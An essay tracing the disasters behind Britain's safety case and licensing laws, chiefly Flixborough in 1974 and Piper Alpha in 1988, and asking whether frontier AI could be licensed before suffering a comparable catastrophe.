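# The disasters behind Britain's safety case laws, and frontier AI without a comparable catastrophe

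## Safety cases, licensing and focusing events

British law forbids some dangerous activities until a regulator has agreed that the operator can carry them out safely. For instance, an oil company may not run a North Sea platform until the regulator has accepted its safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that the platform is safe enough to operate. Accounts of such laws usually begin with disasters, especially the explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in 1974, the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, and the rail crashes at Clapham in 1988 and Ladbroke Grove in 1999.

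Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has had serious incidents but, so far as anyone knew in October 2026, no catastrophe comparable to the disasters behind Britain's safety case laws. If such laws only ever follow a disaster, frontier AI will probably not get one until it has had a disaster too. Governments could act earlier if some of these laws were passed without a disaster.

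### What a safety case contains

In *The Development of Safety Legislation* (1996), Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, describes what an offshore safety case has to show. The operator must demonstrate that its management system is good enough to keep it within the law and that it has adequate arrangements for auditing that system. It must also show that it has identified every major hazard, evaluated the risks and reduced them to the lowest level that is "reasonably practicable". Railway safety cases had much the same parts. Johnson's *Safety Cases* lists a safety policy with objectives, a risk assessment, the management systems and the measures that control the risks.

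In a safety case covering a gas fire on a platform, for example, the operator first describes how gas could leak from the processing equipment and ignite, and how smoke could cut the crew off from the lifeboats. It then sets out its safety measures, which might include gas detectors, valves that shut off the flow, and a temporary refuge where the crew can shelter until they can leave. Finally, it gives evidence that the measures work, such as a calculation of how long the refuge would withstand the worst foreseeable fire, records of valve tests, and timings from drills that show the crew can get away before the refuge fails.

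The operator chooses the refuge, because a large fixed platform and a small one with nobody normally aboard need different things. A. C. Barrell ran the offshore division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the body that enforces British workplace safety law, when it was drafting the offshore rules in 1992. He explained in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* that HSE would be responsive to an operator with a convincing case for its own arrangements, but that this did not make everything negotiable. Writing the case forces managers to work out what could go wrong on their own installation, which only they can run safely afterwards, and he thought this mattered more than the regulator's convenience.

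The standard form of the "reasonably practicable" legal test comes from Lord Justice Asquith's judgment in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which Cullen quotes. The owner weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave the risk alone only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. An operator therefore cannot reject a safety measure just because the sacrifice slightly outweighs the benefit. The operator must do this weighing before any accident, and Barrell notes that the burden of proof stays with the duty holder, the company or person with the legal duty.

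### Notification, safety reports and acceptance

The law can require much less of an operator than an accepted safety case. The lightest form of control is notification, which requires the operator only to tell an authority what it is doing or where. For example, under the Fire Precautions Act 1971, an occupier had to tell the fire authority before changing the use of certified premises. Notification gives inspectors an address and a reason to visit, but it does not include an argument that the activity is safe.

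A safety report requires more. From 1984 the Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations (CIMAH) required large chemical sites to send HSE a document describing their major hazards and the controls on them. Cullen explains that HSE did not formally approve or accept the document, but could keep demanding improvements until it was satisfied with the information. Cullen calls this document a safety case, but Barrell's term, "safety report", is better here because it makes the legal difference clear.

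Acceptance, the strictest grade, is the regulator's formal decision that a safety case is adequate. Without it, the activity may not start or continue. The offshore regulations of 1992 require acceptance. They also allow the authorities to prosecute an operator that departs from the procedures in its own safety case, an arrangement Cullen calls "self-regulation fenced with criminal sanctions". The railway regulations of 1994 followed the same pattern with one variation. Johnson reports that train operators sent their cases to the company that controlled the track, and that the government's railway inspectorate checked only that this company had considered them properly.

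The difference between a safety report and an accepted safety case matters when the regulator remains unconvinced. A platform without an accepted case has no right to operate, but a site that has submitted a poor safety report can continue unless the regulator uses another power to stop it. In daily work the difference may look small, since HSE could press for improvements under either. Barrell defended the acceptance requirement, arguing that it would be inconsistent to demand a demonstration of safety and then neither accept nor reject it. He also argued that offshore workers deserved more assurance than the onshore rules gave because they were isolated and exposed.

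A licence has the same grade as acceptance, because it too makes the activity illegal until a regulator approves it. The term "licensing regime" covers both. A licensing authority sets its own conditions, whereas whoever writes a safety case proposes the arrangements that will then bind them. Licences are also much older. Britain licensed explosives factories under an Act of 1875, petroleum stores under one of 1928 and nuclear sites under one of 1965.

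Such tight control has drawbacks. The regulator has to employ people who can judge the evidence, and operators may come to think that safety is the regulator's job. The threat to withdraw a licence can also be too drastic to use. Cullen recalls that revoking the licence had been the only sanction available to make the operator of the drilling rig Sea Gem follow its safety procedures. The rig's loss led to an inquiry that reported in 1967.

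### The Robens report and the 1974 Act

The legal framework behind most of these regimes came from a general review of workplace safety. In May 1970 the employment secretary, Barbara Castle, appointed a committee under Lord Robens to examine the whole subject, which no earlier committee had done. About 1,000 people a year were dying at work. The committee said the review was needed because deaths had shown no clear downward trend during the 1960s, and because industry was using toxic and explosive substances on a far larger scale, which created new dangers. It did not give any one accident as the reason.

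*Safety and Health at Work* (Robens and colleagues, 1972) found "too much law". Nearly 500 sets of detailed rules supplemented nine groups of statutes, and seven inspectorates enforced them in England alone. Some of the rules dealt with felt hats, or with an obsolete way of making lead compounds. Replacing them was slow, as new regulations under the main factory and office Acts had recently taken five years on average to get from first draft to law, and one had taken fifteen. The Robens committee's deeper complaint was that all this detail led people to see safety as something that outsiders imposed, when the primary responsibility lay with those who created the risks and those who worked with them.

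The committee's answer was to write regulations as goals wherever possible and leave the methods to codes and guidance, which are easier to change. Cullen gives examples of a detailed rule and a goal. In 1862 a broken pumping-engine beam blocked the only shaft of Hartley Colliery in Northumberland, and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later a new law required every seam to have at least two shafts or outlets, which an inspector can check by counting. The offshore fire regulations of 1995 require the duty holder to take "appropriate measures" to protect people from fire and explosion, and the duty holder must work out what those are. A goal like this stays useful longer than a detailed rule, but it leaves the inspector with more to judge. A safety case is one way to put the operator's reasoning in writing so that someone can assess it.

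The Robens committee supported licensing but wanted it used "very selectively", mainly for high-hazard installations such as bulk stores of dangerous chemicals. It turned down proposals to spread licensing widely, because licensing takes a lot of staff and can weaken the operator's own sense of responsibility. Two years before Flixborough, it also recommended a power to require prior approval for new types of installation that involved intrinsically dangerous substances.

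The government moved fairly quickly. The employment secretary, Maurice Macmillan, presented the report to the House of Commons on 19 July 1972 (Hansard, 1972). By October the government was consulting unions and employers with the aim of legislating in the 1973–74 session. The Health and Safety at Work Act became law in July 1974. Ministers had planned a general safety law well before the explosion that people often associate with it.

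The Act gives employers broad duties to protect, so far as is reasonably practicable, both their own workers (section 2) and anyone else their work might endanger (section 3). It also led to two new national bodies, the Health and Safety Commission (HSC) in 1974 and HSE in 1975, according to History of OSH's *Reflections on Robens*. HSC proposed rules and HSE enforced them, until the two merged in 2008.

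Section 15 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* lets a minister make regulations for the Act's general purposes, and those regulations can repeal or change older safety law. This matters for the history of licensing because a new control regime no longer needed its own Act of Parliament. The Robens committee had accepted that this would reduce Parliament's direct control over the details, reasoning that Parliament had no time for them anyway.

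The power allows a minister to act but does not compel one to. It also did not at first extend to older offshore law. Barrell describes how Parliament had to pass the Offshore Safety Act 1992 to bring that law under the 1974 Act, so that section 15 regulations could replace it. Still, after 1974 a shortage of parliamentary time was a much weaker excuse for having no licensing regime.

### What a public inquiry can do

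After a serious accident, a minister may order a public inquiry, an official investigation usually held in public and led by a judge or senior lawyer. The inquiry reports on what happened and why, and recommends changes, but it cannot make law. Ministers decide which recommendations to adopt, and Parliament has to pass any Act needed to carry them out.

Ministers have used that freedom in different ways. Barrell records that the government immediately accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations on Piper Alpha. An earlier inquiry, held after a crane jib fell on a passing coach at Brent Cross in London in 1964 and killed seven passengers, suggested amending the Factories Act to protect the public as well as workers. Robens and colleagues found that nobody had acted on the suggestion.

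After a colliery waste tip slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan in 1966, the tribunal that investigated the disaster wanted mines inspectors to consider the safety of everybody near a mine. Parliament instead passed a narrower Act about tips. A disaster and a critical report are therefore not enough to explain a new law, because somebody in government also had to choose it.

### Focusing events and the claim to be tested

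Political scientists call a sudden disaster that puts a problem in front of policymakers a focusing event. The term comes from John Kingdon's work on how issues reach the political agenda, and Thomas Birkland, an American political scientist, gave it a narrower meaning. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), a conference paper, Birkland repeats the definition from his 1997 book *After Disaster*, a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. A *potential* focusing event, in his definition, is

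- rare,
- harmful, or a sign of possible harm to come,
- felt by a specific community, which may be a place or a group with a shared interest, and
- known to elites and the general public at the same time.

He also stresses that such events are sudden and that nobody in the policy debate can plan them.

These criteria exclude a good deal of harm. Asbestosis killed 112 people in Britain in 1968, more than many famous accidents, but those deaths were not a focusing event by Birkland's definition because they happened one at a time, years after the victims had breathed the dust. Britain nevertheless introduced licensing for asbestos work in 1983.

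Birkland uses the word "potential" because nobody can tell how much attention an event will attract until its effects have played out, and he warns that an event does not guarantee a change in policy. If "focusing event" meant only a disaster that changed the law, the claim that focusing events change the law would be true by definition. Testing that claim requires selecting disasters by their features and then looking at what followed, including cases where the law did not change.

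Barrell, writing as a practitioner in 1992, said that experience worldwide suggests "it often requires a major accident" to draw attention to weak regulation and prompt a fundamental review. Twenty years earlier, Robens and colleagues had called it "a melancholy fact" that much preventive law followed unforeseen disasters. Their examples were the controls on new medicines after thalidomide, the law on colliery tips after Aberfan, and fire safety rules influenced by a mill fire in Keighley that killed eight people.

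Barrell says "often" and the committee says "much", and neither is talking about licensing in particular. It is easy to slide from their statements to a far stronger claim, that no licensing regime arises without a disaster. The weak form of that claim is that disasters only make licensing likelier or bring it sooner. Trying to license frontier AI before a catastrophe is close to hopeless if the strong form is true, but only harder if the weak form is.

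One clear case of a licensing regime with no disaster behind it would refute the strong form. The weak form is harder to test. Barrell supports his remark with a list of accidents that led to new rules, but such a list cannot settle the matter because it leaves out disasters that changed little and laws passed without a disaster. It is also hard to know what governments would have done anyway. Birkland allows that an event may simply break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend. For example, a proposal to license hazardous chemical sites had been in print for two years when the Flixborough plant exploded, so the explosion could at most have helped to turn the idea into law.

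## Flixborough, 1974: licensing considered, safety reports adopted

Less than four weeks after the Flixborough explosion, the employment secretary, Michael Foot, named licensing as an option for hazardous chemical plants. The Act that Parliament passed the following month gave ministers the power to introduce it. But the regulations that arrived in 1984 required only a safety report, not a licence, and HSE did not have to accept the report.

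### The temporary pipe

The fullest account of the accident is the Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975), the report of a Court of Inquiry under Roger Parker, a senior barrister. The Court sat for 70 days and heard 173 witnesses. The works stood among fields beside the River Trent in north Lincolnshire and belonged to Nypro, a company jointly owned by Dutch State Mines and Britain's National Coal Board. The works made caprolactam, the raw material for one kind of nylon. In 1972 Nypro completed a new plant there that reacted cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, with air.

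The reaction took place in a row of six steel vessels, each 14 inches lower than the one before, so that the liquid ran down the row by gravity. The cyclohexane was under a pressure of 8.8 kg/cm², roughly four times that in a car tyre. Its temperature was 155°C, well above its boiling point in the open air, so any that escaped would quickly turn to vapour. Short pipes 28 inches wide joined the vessels. Each pipe included a bellows, a flexible steel section like a concertina, which gave the metal room to expand as it heated.

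On the evening of 27 March 1974 staff found cyclohexane leaking from the fifth reactor, and the next morning the plant manager saw a crack about six feet long. Managers met that day and decided to remove the reactor, bridge the gap with a pipe and start up again. Only one of them, an area engineer called Blackman, was seriously worried about restarting before anyone knew why the reactor had cracked or whether the other five had the same fault. The works engineer had left early in the year and Nypro had not yet replaced him. Nobody on site had both the mechanical training and the authority to insist on a delay.

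The largest suitable pipe on the site was 20 inches wide. The two openings were at different heights, so the workshop welded three lengths into a dog-leg. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. Staff had checked that a straight pipe of that width would carry the flow and hold the pressure, but nobody did the calculation for a bent one.

The danger came from the bend in the pipe. The pressure pushed on the bellows at each end with a force of about 38 tonnes. Because the two ends were out of line, these forces had a turning effect on the pipe and pushed the bellows sideways, which bellows are not designed to withstand. The manufacturer clearly warned in its guide against using two bellows out of line without proper support, but Nypro's engineers had not consulted it. They rested the pipe on scaffold poles, with nothing to hold it down or stop it moving sideways.

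Before restarting the plant, they tested the assembly for leaks at 9 kg/cm². The plant's safety valves opened at 11 kg/cm², and the relevant British Standard called for a test above that pressure. The Court thought such a test would almost certainly have broken the assembly and so prevented the disaster. The plant was running again by 1 April, and the pipe caused no trouble for two months.

### The explosion

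Nypro shut the plant down on 29 May to repair another leak and began to restart it early on Saturday 1 June. Pressure rose as the plant warmed up. Operators could release the excess gas, but they were short of nitrogen, which the plant needed to run safely, so they had reason to release as little as possible. The last shift's actions are partly inferred, because the explosion killed everyone in the control room and destroyed the records. The Court concluded that the combination of temperature and pressure had become more severe than any the pipe had previously been exposed to, though no higher than careful operators might be expected to allow. The bellows buckled and the pipe folded and tore away, leaving two holes 28 inches wide.

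Cyclohexane poured out and formed a vapour cloud, which drifted until it ignited, possibly on hot surfaces at the works' hydrogen plant. The cloud exploded at about 4.53 pm, roughly half a minute after witnesses heard the first noise.

The explosion killed 28 people on the site, 18 of them in the control room, and injured 36 others there. It also destroyed the main office block, which was empty, so the toll would have been much higher on a weekday. Nobody outside the works died, but the police recorded 53 casualties among people outside, and hundreds more had minor injuries. A preliminary survey found damage to 1,821 houses and 167 shops and factories. In Flixborough village, the blast damaged 72 of the 79 houses. A year later, Sir Bernard Braine, the MP for Canvey Island in Essex, told the Commons that 3,000 people within three miles had had to leave their homes, according to Hansard (1975),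 the official record of debates.

Sources differ on how much cyclohexane escaped. The Court's summary gives the amount only as "large quantities". *Major Hazards*, by Williams, an HSE official, puts it at "several tonnes", while *Flixborough*, by Turney, a chemical engineer, has "many tons". A rough calculation makes tens of tonnes more likely than a few. The Court estimated that the explosion had the force of 15 to 45 tons of TNT. Burning cyclohexane releases about ten times as much energy as the same weight of TNT, but a cloud in the open turns only a small share of that energy into blast. Even if the share was a tenth, which is towards the high end of usual estimates, the cloud must have held 15 to 45 tonnes.

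There was also a dispute about what broke the bypass pipe. Experts advising Nypro argued that a smaller pipe nearby had burst first and that a minor explosion there had caused the bypass to fail. The Court rejected this theory because it required a long chain of unlikely events, but HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974* still mentions a fire on the smaller pipe as a possible cause. On either account, the main explosion came from the failure of a bypass that nobody had properly designed.

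### What was already under way

Factory inspectors recognised the danger of large chemical plants before Flixborough. Barrell, in *Developments in the Control of Major Hazards*, traces official concern to the chief inspector's annual report for 1967. Companies had been building bigger plants to save money, often close to housing, and accidents abroad showed what might happen. The chief inspector raised the subject again in his report for 1971. In 1972 a government circular urged local authorities to consult the inspectorate before giving planning permission for an installation that might cause a major hazard. The Robens committee recommended selective licensing the same year.

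The Health and Safety at Work Bill was already going through Parliament when the plant exploded. Foot announced his response on 27 June 1974 (Hansard, 1974). The Court of Inquiry would establish the causes and any immediate lessons. The new Health and Safety Commission would take up the wider problem of large hazardous plants as soon as the Bill became law. Foot noted that Robens had specifically recommended this. To save time, he would set up an expert committee at once to report to the Commission, so that the Commission could advise ministers on further steps, "including the licensing of plants which present particular hazards".

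Foot said little about licensing in the exchanges that followed. He told MPs that the one "incontrovertible" lesson so far was the need to recruit more factory inspectors and pay them better. Bob Cryer, a Labour MP, said some members doubted the Bill would prevent another Flixborough and asked whether Foot would introduce further legislation to strengthen it. Foot replied that the Commission could do its work under the Bill as it stood and that ministers would take account of Flixborough when drawing up the regulations.

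Later accounts have confused this order of events. Turney lists the 1974 Act among the things that followed Flixborough, which is chronologically correct but wrongly suggests that the explosion led to the Act. Williams places the creation of HSC and HSE just before the explosion, but both came after it. The explosion led to the expert committee, but not to the Act or the two bodies.

### What became of the licensing option

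Foot gave the Commons the committee's terms of reference in November 1974 (Hansard, 1974). The committee was to identify the types of non-nuclear installation that could present major hazards and to advise on controls "appropriate to the nature and degree of hazard". These terms did not mention licensing but were broad enough to include it. The committee became the Advisory Committee on Major Hazards and published reports in 1976, 1979 and 1984.

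Ministers kept licensing open as an option. In an answer in Hansard (1975), the government said that the new Act contained powers to license hazardous industrial premises and that a licence could set safety distances around them, but that such controls had to wait for the committee. In May 1975 Harold Walker, a junior employment minister, presented the Court's findings to the Commons. He said in Hansard (1975) that the committee would consider what conditions would be necessary "if licensing was required in special circumstances". This was already narrower than a general licence for dangerous plants.

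There was a case for licensing. Walker told the House he was astonished to learn that no regulations covered pressurised processes like the one at Flixborough. A company could start up such a plant without anyone outside it having judged the plant safe. MPs from other industrial areas were frightened too. Braine, for example, represented 31,500 people on Canvey Island, who lived beside the country's largest methane store, with oil and chemical tanks nearby. The only two roads out met at a single roundabout.

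Yet the strategy that the committee put forward in its first report had no general licence in it. As Williams describes it, the strategy had three parts:

- identification, in which operators would recognise that they had a major hazard and notify the authorities of it
- prevention and control, in which they would assess the risks and take suitable precautions
- mitigation, which meant keeping housing away from the plants and planning for emergencies.

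Neither Williams nor Barrell explains why the committee preferred this to licensing. The surrounding evidence suggests several likely reasons but doesn't prove any of them.

Flixborough already had a licensing system, and it had failed. Under the Petroleum (Consolidation) Act 1928, local authorities licensed the storage of certain flammable liquids. At the time of the explosion Nypro was storing 330,000 gallons of cyclohexane, 66,000 of naphtha, 26,400 of benzene and smaller amounts of toluene and gasolene, but the only licences covered 7,000 gallons of naphtha and 1,500 of gasolene. The Court found that the unlicensed storage had no effect on the disaster, but it called a system that could lead to such results "clearly useless" and recommended a review. One could read this as a case for better licensing, and it certainly showed that a licence achieves little if nobody enforces it.

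Licensing a plant before it opens was also poorly suited to preventing an accident like this one. The Court praised the original plant as well designed and found no unacceptable risk in it, so a regulator would probably have approved it. The danger came from the bypass, which Nypro designed and fitted in a few days. A licence could have forbidden changes without approval, but Nypro's managers saw the bypass as a routine plumbing job and might never have asked. The Court's own remedy addressed modifications more directly. It wanted any pressure system containing hazardous materials to be inspected and tested after a significant modification, before the plant restarted, by a person the authorities recognised as competent.

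Licensing would also have tied up expert staff, a problem that had already troubled Robens. Some companies sent HSE hazard surveys before any law required them, and Barrell, in *Assessment of Chemical Plant for the Proposed Hazardous Installations*, was unimpressed by many of them. Some listed things that could go wrong, such as corrosion or operator error, with no explanation. Others rested on assumptions without supporting data, which HSE could check only by "employing disproportionate resources". A licensing authority would have had to do this checking for every plant before deciding whether it could run.

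The 1974 Act let inspectors require immediate remedies and prohibit dangerous activities, so a licence was no longer the only way to stop a dangerous plant. But inspectors would still have to find the danger before they could use these powers.

The idea of licensing did not disappear immediately. In November 1978 the Liberal MP Cyril Smith raised the possibility of requiring an HSE certificate with every planning application for a notifiable site, setting out the conditions that would make the proposal acceptable. The minister replied that the committee was examining the question and the government was awaiting its second report (Hansard, 1978). Barrell mentions that by the end of 1984 there were proposals to require planning authorities' "consent" for hazardous installations. Such consent would be a kind of licence, but granted by the authority that decides where things are built.

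### From draft regulations to the Seveso Directive

After the committee's first report, the Commission waited three months for reactions before deciding what to do, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1976). In 1978 it published draft regulations that sorted sites by the quantity of dangerous substances they held. Sites with smaller quantities would only have to notify HSE, while those with larger quantities would have to carry out a hazard survey or, in some cases, a detailed assessment. The survey would describe the hazards and the precautions against them. Williams gives the threshold for a survey as ten times the quantity that triggered notification.

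Britain never brought in the survey rules. In 1976 a runaway reaction at a pesticide plant in Seveso, in northern Italy, released a toxic cloud containing dioxin, which contaminated almost 2,000 hectares of land and led to the deaths of more than 70,000 animals. The European Community began work on its own law, and Britain and the Community then drafted their rules in parallel for several years. In May 1978 a minister told Parliament that the European talks were still informal and that the HSE officials taking part knew the two sets of rules had to be compatible (Hansard, 1978).

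The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive on the major accident hazards* (1979) listed the accident at Flixborough first, followed by those at Beek in the Netherlands, where an explosion killed 14 people in 1975, and at Seveso and Manfredonia in Italy. It attributed the decision to prepare a directive to debates in the European Parliament and the Council of Ministers after Seveso.

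The Commission also reviewed the law in the nine member states, and its findings show that the link between disasters and licensing is not simple. France and Belgium already licensed dangerous factories under systems that went back to a Napoleonic decree of 1810. West Germany, Denmark, Luxembourg and the Netherlands also had various licensing laws. But most of this legislation dealt with pollution or with workers' safety in normal operation, and the Commission judged that it was often incomplete on major accidents, so a factory could hold a licence without anyone having worked out what would happen if a reactor burst.

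The Commission therefore proposed to require information and analysis, whatever licensing system a country already had. Manufacturers handling large quantities of the most dangerous substances would have to send the authorities a detailed safety report. The Commission limited the number of sites covered to avoid overwhelming the authorities with paperwork. It argued that notification would allow a permanent dialogue between companies and regulators. The authorities could still impose further measures at any time.

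The Council adopted the Seveso Directive in 1982. In the same year, Britain enacted the first part of its own scheme, the Notification of Installations Handling Hazardous Substances Regulations. By late 1984 these covered about 1,750 sites, and HSE could tell local authorities and the emergency services where those sites were. The CIMAH regulations of 1984 replaced the survey stage and put the Directive into British law.

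### What CIMAH required

CIMAH required operators of all the sites it covered to show in general terms that they had their hazards under control. The most dangerous ones also had to plan for emergencies, inform people living nearby about the risks and write a safety report. Barrell, writing just before the regulations became law, expected this top tier to include about 250 sites with large stocks, and around 1,000 more with smaller amounts of very toxic, flammable or explosive materials. According to Williams, the report had to describe

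- the dangerous substances on the site,
- the installation itself,
- the management system,
- the major accidents that could happen, and
- the measures to prevent them, control them and limit their effects.

For a plant like Nypro's, that would have meant explaining how hot cyclohexane might escape from the reactors, how far the vapour might spread and what would stop a small failure from becoming a large one. Companies had to update their reports every three years, or sooner if circumstances changed. Williams recalls that industry and HSE argued over how much detail to include, whether companies had to quantify the risks, and how far the findings might require them to fit new safety devices to old plant.

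A new site had to submit its report at least three months before it started operating. HSE then evaluated the report, but the site could start without having it accepted, which the offshore regulations of 1992 would require. According to Barrell, existing chemical sites had until January 1989, almost fifteen years after the explosion, to produce a report. In 1999 the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH) replaced CIMAH and put more weight on demonstrating that safeguards were adequate, rather than just describing them. A 2015 version is now in force.

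It is doubtful whether a safety report would have prevented the Flixborough explosion. The Commission's 1979 proposal would have required a manufacturer to revise its report and inform the authorities before making a modification that could affect the risk of a major accident, but Nypro's managers did not realise that their modification could affect that risk. Writing a report would not have given the plant the engineer it lacked, though it might have made the managers think harder about what a large leak would do, since the Court found that nobody involved in designing the plant had foreseen an instantaneous disaster.

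### How much was due to Flixborough

Barrell, who worked on these hazards at HSE, credited Flixborough "more than any other" event with concentrating the minds of the people involved. He thought it had transformed the public's view of industrial danger and created the political will for control. His judgement fits the dates. Inspectors had been raising concerns for seven years before the explosion, but little legislation had resulted. Foot announced an expert committee within a month of the explosion, and the committee's first report led to draft regulations in 1978. Britain might have reached the same point through the 1974 Act alone, but probably more slowly, because the new Commission had much else to do.

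The duty to write a safety report owes more to Seveso. Williams says the Community's plans displaced the British survey rules. He and Barrell both say that British ideas had shaped the Directive, and the British draft gives this some support, since it already called for much of the same information about substances, plant, hazards and emergency plans. However, both men worked for HSE and had reason to be proud of its influence. The Netherlands had made detailed safety reports compulsory before either Britain or the Community, in a law of 1977.

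Britain had its own draft survey rules six years before CIMAH, so waiting for the European Directive probably delayed them. Once the Directive was in force, though, a British government could no longer shelve the duty if industry complained about the cost or ministers lost interest.

Flixborough meets every part of Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event, and the conditions for licensing afterwards were unusually good. A committee had already recommended it, a minister had raised it in the Commons and the legal power was in place within two months. The government still chose a weaker control and took ten years to introduce it, which is strong evidence against the idea that a bad enough disaster will produce a licensing regime by itself. The case leaves open whether such a regime can arise without a disaster.

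## Piper Alpha, 1988: safety cases that the regulator must accept

CIMAH covered chemical sites on land but not oil and gas platforms at sea, so the operator of the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea never had to write a safety report explaining how gas might escape or how the crew would survive a fire. On 6 July 1988, a leak and the fires that followed destroyed the platform and killed 167 people. Less than five years later, new regulations required a safety case for every offshore installation. After a transitional period, it became illegal to operate an installation unless HSE had accepted its safety case.

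### The pump and the missing valve

Occidental Petroleum operated Piper Alpha, a platform about 175 km from Aberdeen. According to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*, the platform began production in 1976, mainly of oil, and later processed gas as well. Pipelines connected it to two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan. On its lower deck, two pumps, A and B, moved condensate into the oil pipeline to shore. Condensate is liquid that separates out of natural gas, and here it was mainly propane. One pump could do the work while the other was on standby.

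Nobody can be certain how the leak began, because most of the equipment stayed on the seabed and key witnesses had died. According to The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha*, the public inquiry could conclusively rule out only a few of the suggested causes, but many of them required several unlikely events in a row. The explanation the inquiry thought most likely starts with routine maintenance.

Pump A's drive coupling was vibrating badly, so staff decided to shut the pump down for repair and do its 24-month maintenance at the same time (Sylvester-Evans, 1990, summarising the witnesses' evidence). Workers also removed the pump's pressure safety valve, which would have released liquid if the pressure rose too high. They covered the open pipe ends with blind flanges, metal plates bolted on as temporary lids. Nobody checked that the plates were tight enough to hold pressure.

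Each of these jobs had its own permit to work, a form that authorises a task and should prevent it from clashing with other work. The permit for the pump did not mention the one for the valve. Because of the way Occidental organised its permits, operators could have learned that the valve was missing only by going to look, according to Lloyd's Market Association's *Piper Alpha* (2025). The day shift also failed to tell the night shift about the valve at handover.

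That evening pump B stopped and would not restart. Liquid was building up in the equipment that separated it from the gas, and if the level kept rising, the whole platform would shut down. The night shift knew pump A was out of service for maintenance but believed the work had not yet begun, according to the Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Piper Alpha incident summary*. If they had been right, pump A would have been safe to use. They restored its power and tried to start it, and condensate escaped from one of the blind flanges. The inquiry thought as little as 30 kg, leaking over thirty seconds, could have caused the first explosion.

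### How a small leak destroyed the platform

The leak was perhaps a thousandth the size of the one at Flixborough, but six times as many people died. The explosion cut off the main power and disabled the control room, and the fire-water system failed soon afterwards. Summarising the inquiry's findings, Vielvoye (1990) reported that Occidental kept its diesel fire pumps on manual control while divers were working, despite a recommendation to change the practice. Even if the pumps had been running, many spray heads would have delivered no water because scale had blocked them.

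Oil from a broken pipe fed the fire. Then the gas pipelines failed one after another, and each released more gas into it. The connected platforms, Claymore and Tartan, went on producing for a time after the first explosion. The inquiry found their managers ill prepared for an emergency on Piper and recommended that every operator have a procedure for shutting down when a connected platform had an emergency.

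Many of the crew waited in the accommodation block, where nobody made a systematic attempt to lead them out. The heat made it impossible to leave by helicopter or lifeboat. Most of the 61 survivors climbed down ropes and hoses or jumped into the sea. *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases* (Pape, 1992) reports that 165 workers from the platform and two rescuers died. The inquiry concluded that fewer of the people in the accommodation might have died if someone had told them to get out by any means they could.

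Occidental's permit system had already broken down in an accident in September 1987 that killed a worker, and the government had successfully prosecuted the company. But managers kept assuming that the system worked because nobody reported problems with it. Many other mistakes that night, such as the poor handover and the lack of emergency training, were also failures of management, which an inspector looking only at pipes and valves could easily have missed.

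### The earlier offshore law

The law that governed Piper Alpha also grew out of a disaster, the 1965 collapse of the drilling rig Sea Gem in the North Sea. Barrell writes that the inquiry's findings inspired the Mineral Workings (Offshore Installations) Act 1971, which put a manager in charge of safety on each installation, with powers like those of a ship's captain. Ministers later added regulations on subjects such as emergency procedures and the construction of platforms. Bodies such as Lloyd's Register surveyed and certified the structures on the government's behalf. However, offshore law did not require the company to demonstrate that it could manage a major hazard.

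By the late 1970s, three government agencies were administering three Acts offshore. In September 1978 the Labour government appointed a committee under J. H. Burgoyne, an independent safety consultant, to examine the arrangements. The committee reported in early 1980. It found that the division of responsibilities delayed new regulations, and that the rules overlapped and sometimes conflicted. It wanted one agency to take the lead. MPs recalled after Piper Alpha that it had also wanted regulations that set goals.

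Most members chose the Department of Energy as the lead agency. Its petroleum engineering division already inspected platforms. The two trade union members preferred HSE, because the Department of Energy also sponsored the oil industry and they thought this could create a conflict of interest. The energy minister, Hamish Gray, defended the majority's choice in the Commons (Hansard, 1980). He said his inspectors needed constant access to experts on geology and oil reservoirs, who were scarce and all worked in his department. Tam Dalyell, a Labour MP, objected that another safety body could consult the same experts. Gray replied that safety and reservoir questions had to be considered together.

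The government gave the Department of Energy the leading role and moved four inspectors to it from HSE in February 1981. It had rejected only one of the Burgoyne committee's 62 recommendations outright. By December 1982 it claimed to have implemented 46 in whole or in part, although it then gave the total number of recommendations as 70 (Hansard, 1982).

After the Piper Alpha inquiry reported, Labour's Frank Dobson told the Commons that virtually nothing had been done about Burgoyne's main proposals between 1980 and 1988 (Hansard, 1990). The two accounts are compatible because many of the committee's recommendations concerned details, such as diving, training and fire protection on escape routes, which officials could deal with one at a time. Replacing detailed rules with goals was a far larger job, and it had not happened by 1988. John Wakeham, the energy secretary, replied that ministers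 had followed the committee's majority on which department should regulate. He did not explain why the regulations had changed so little.

Burgoyne's report came out on 6 March 1980. A few weeks later a Norwegian accommodation rig, the Alexander Kielland, overturned in rough weather, killing 123 people, including 24 British nationals. MPs debated the report and its proposals that November, but even after the disaster the government kept offshore safety within the department that sponsored the industry. British ministers may have faced less pressure because the rig was Norwegian and most of the dead were not British.

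### Lord Cullen's inquiry

The government ordered a public inquiry on 13 July 1988, a week after the fire, and appointed Lord Cullen, who would later investigate the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. His inquiry heard 260 witnesses over 13 months. In 1989, while the inquiry was still under way, ministers introduced rules on emergency shutdown valves for pipelines, which limit how much gas can feed a fire, and gave offshore workers the right to elect safety committees.

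Cullen severely criticised the Department of Energy, whose inspectors had visited Piper Alpha in June 1987 and again in June 1988, just before the disaster. He judged these inspections "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety", because they missed faults that were easy to find. Staff shortages were partly to blame. Dobson told the Commons that the department had employed only eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations. Wakeham replied that it now had 60 inspectors, twice as many as in 1980, and had raised their pay by 23 per cent to attract more.

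Cullen doubted that inspection of this kind could effectively check how a company managed safety, even with enough staff. Inspectors visited occasionally and examined a sample of equipment. They might find a corroded pipe, but they would learn little about whether a night shift knew what the day shift had taken apart. He therefore proposed that each company systematically examine its own operations and present the results to the regulator as a safety case. The regulator would then audit the company's management of safety.

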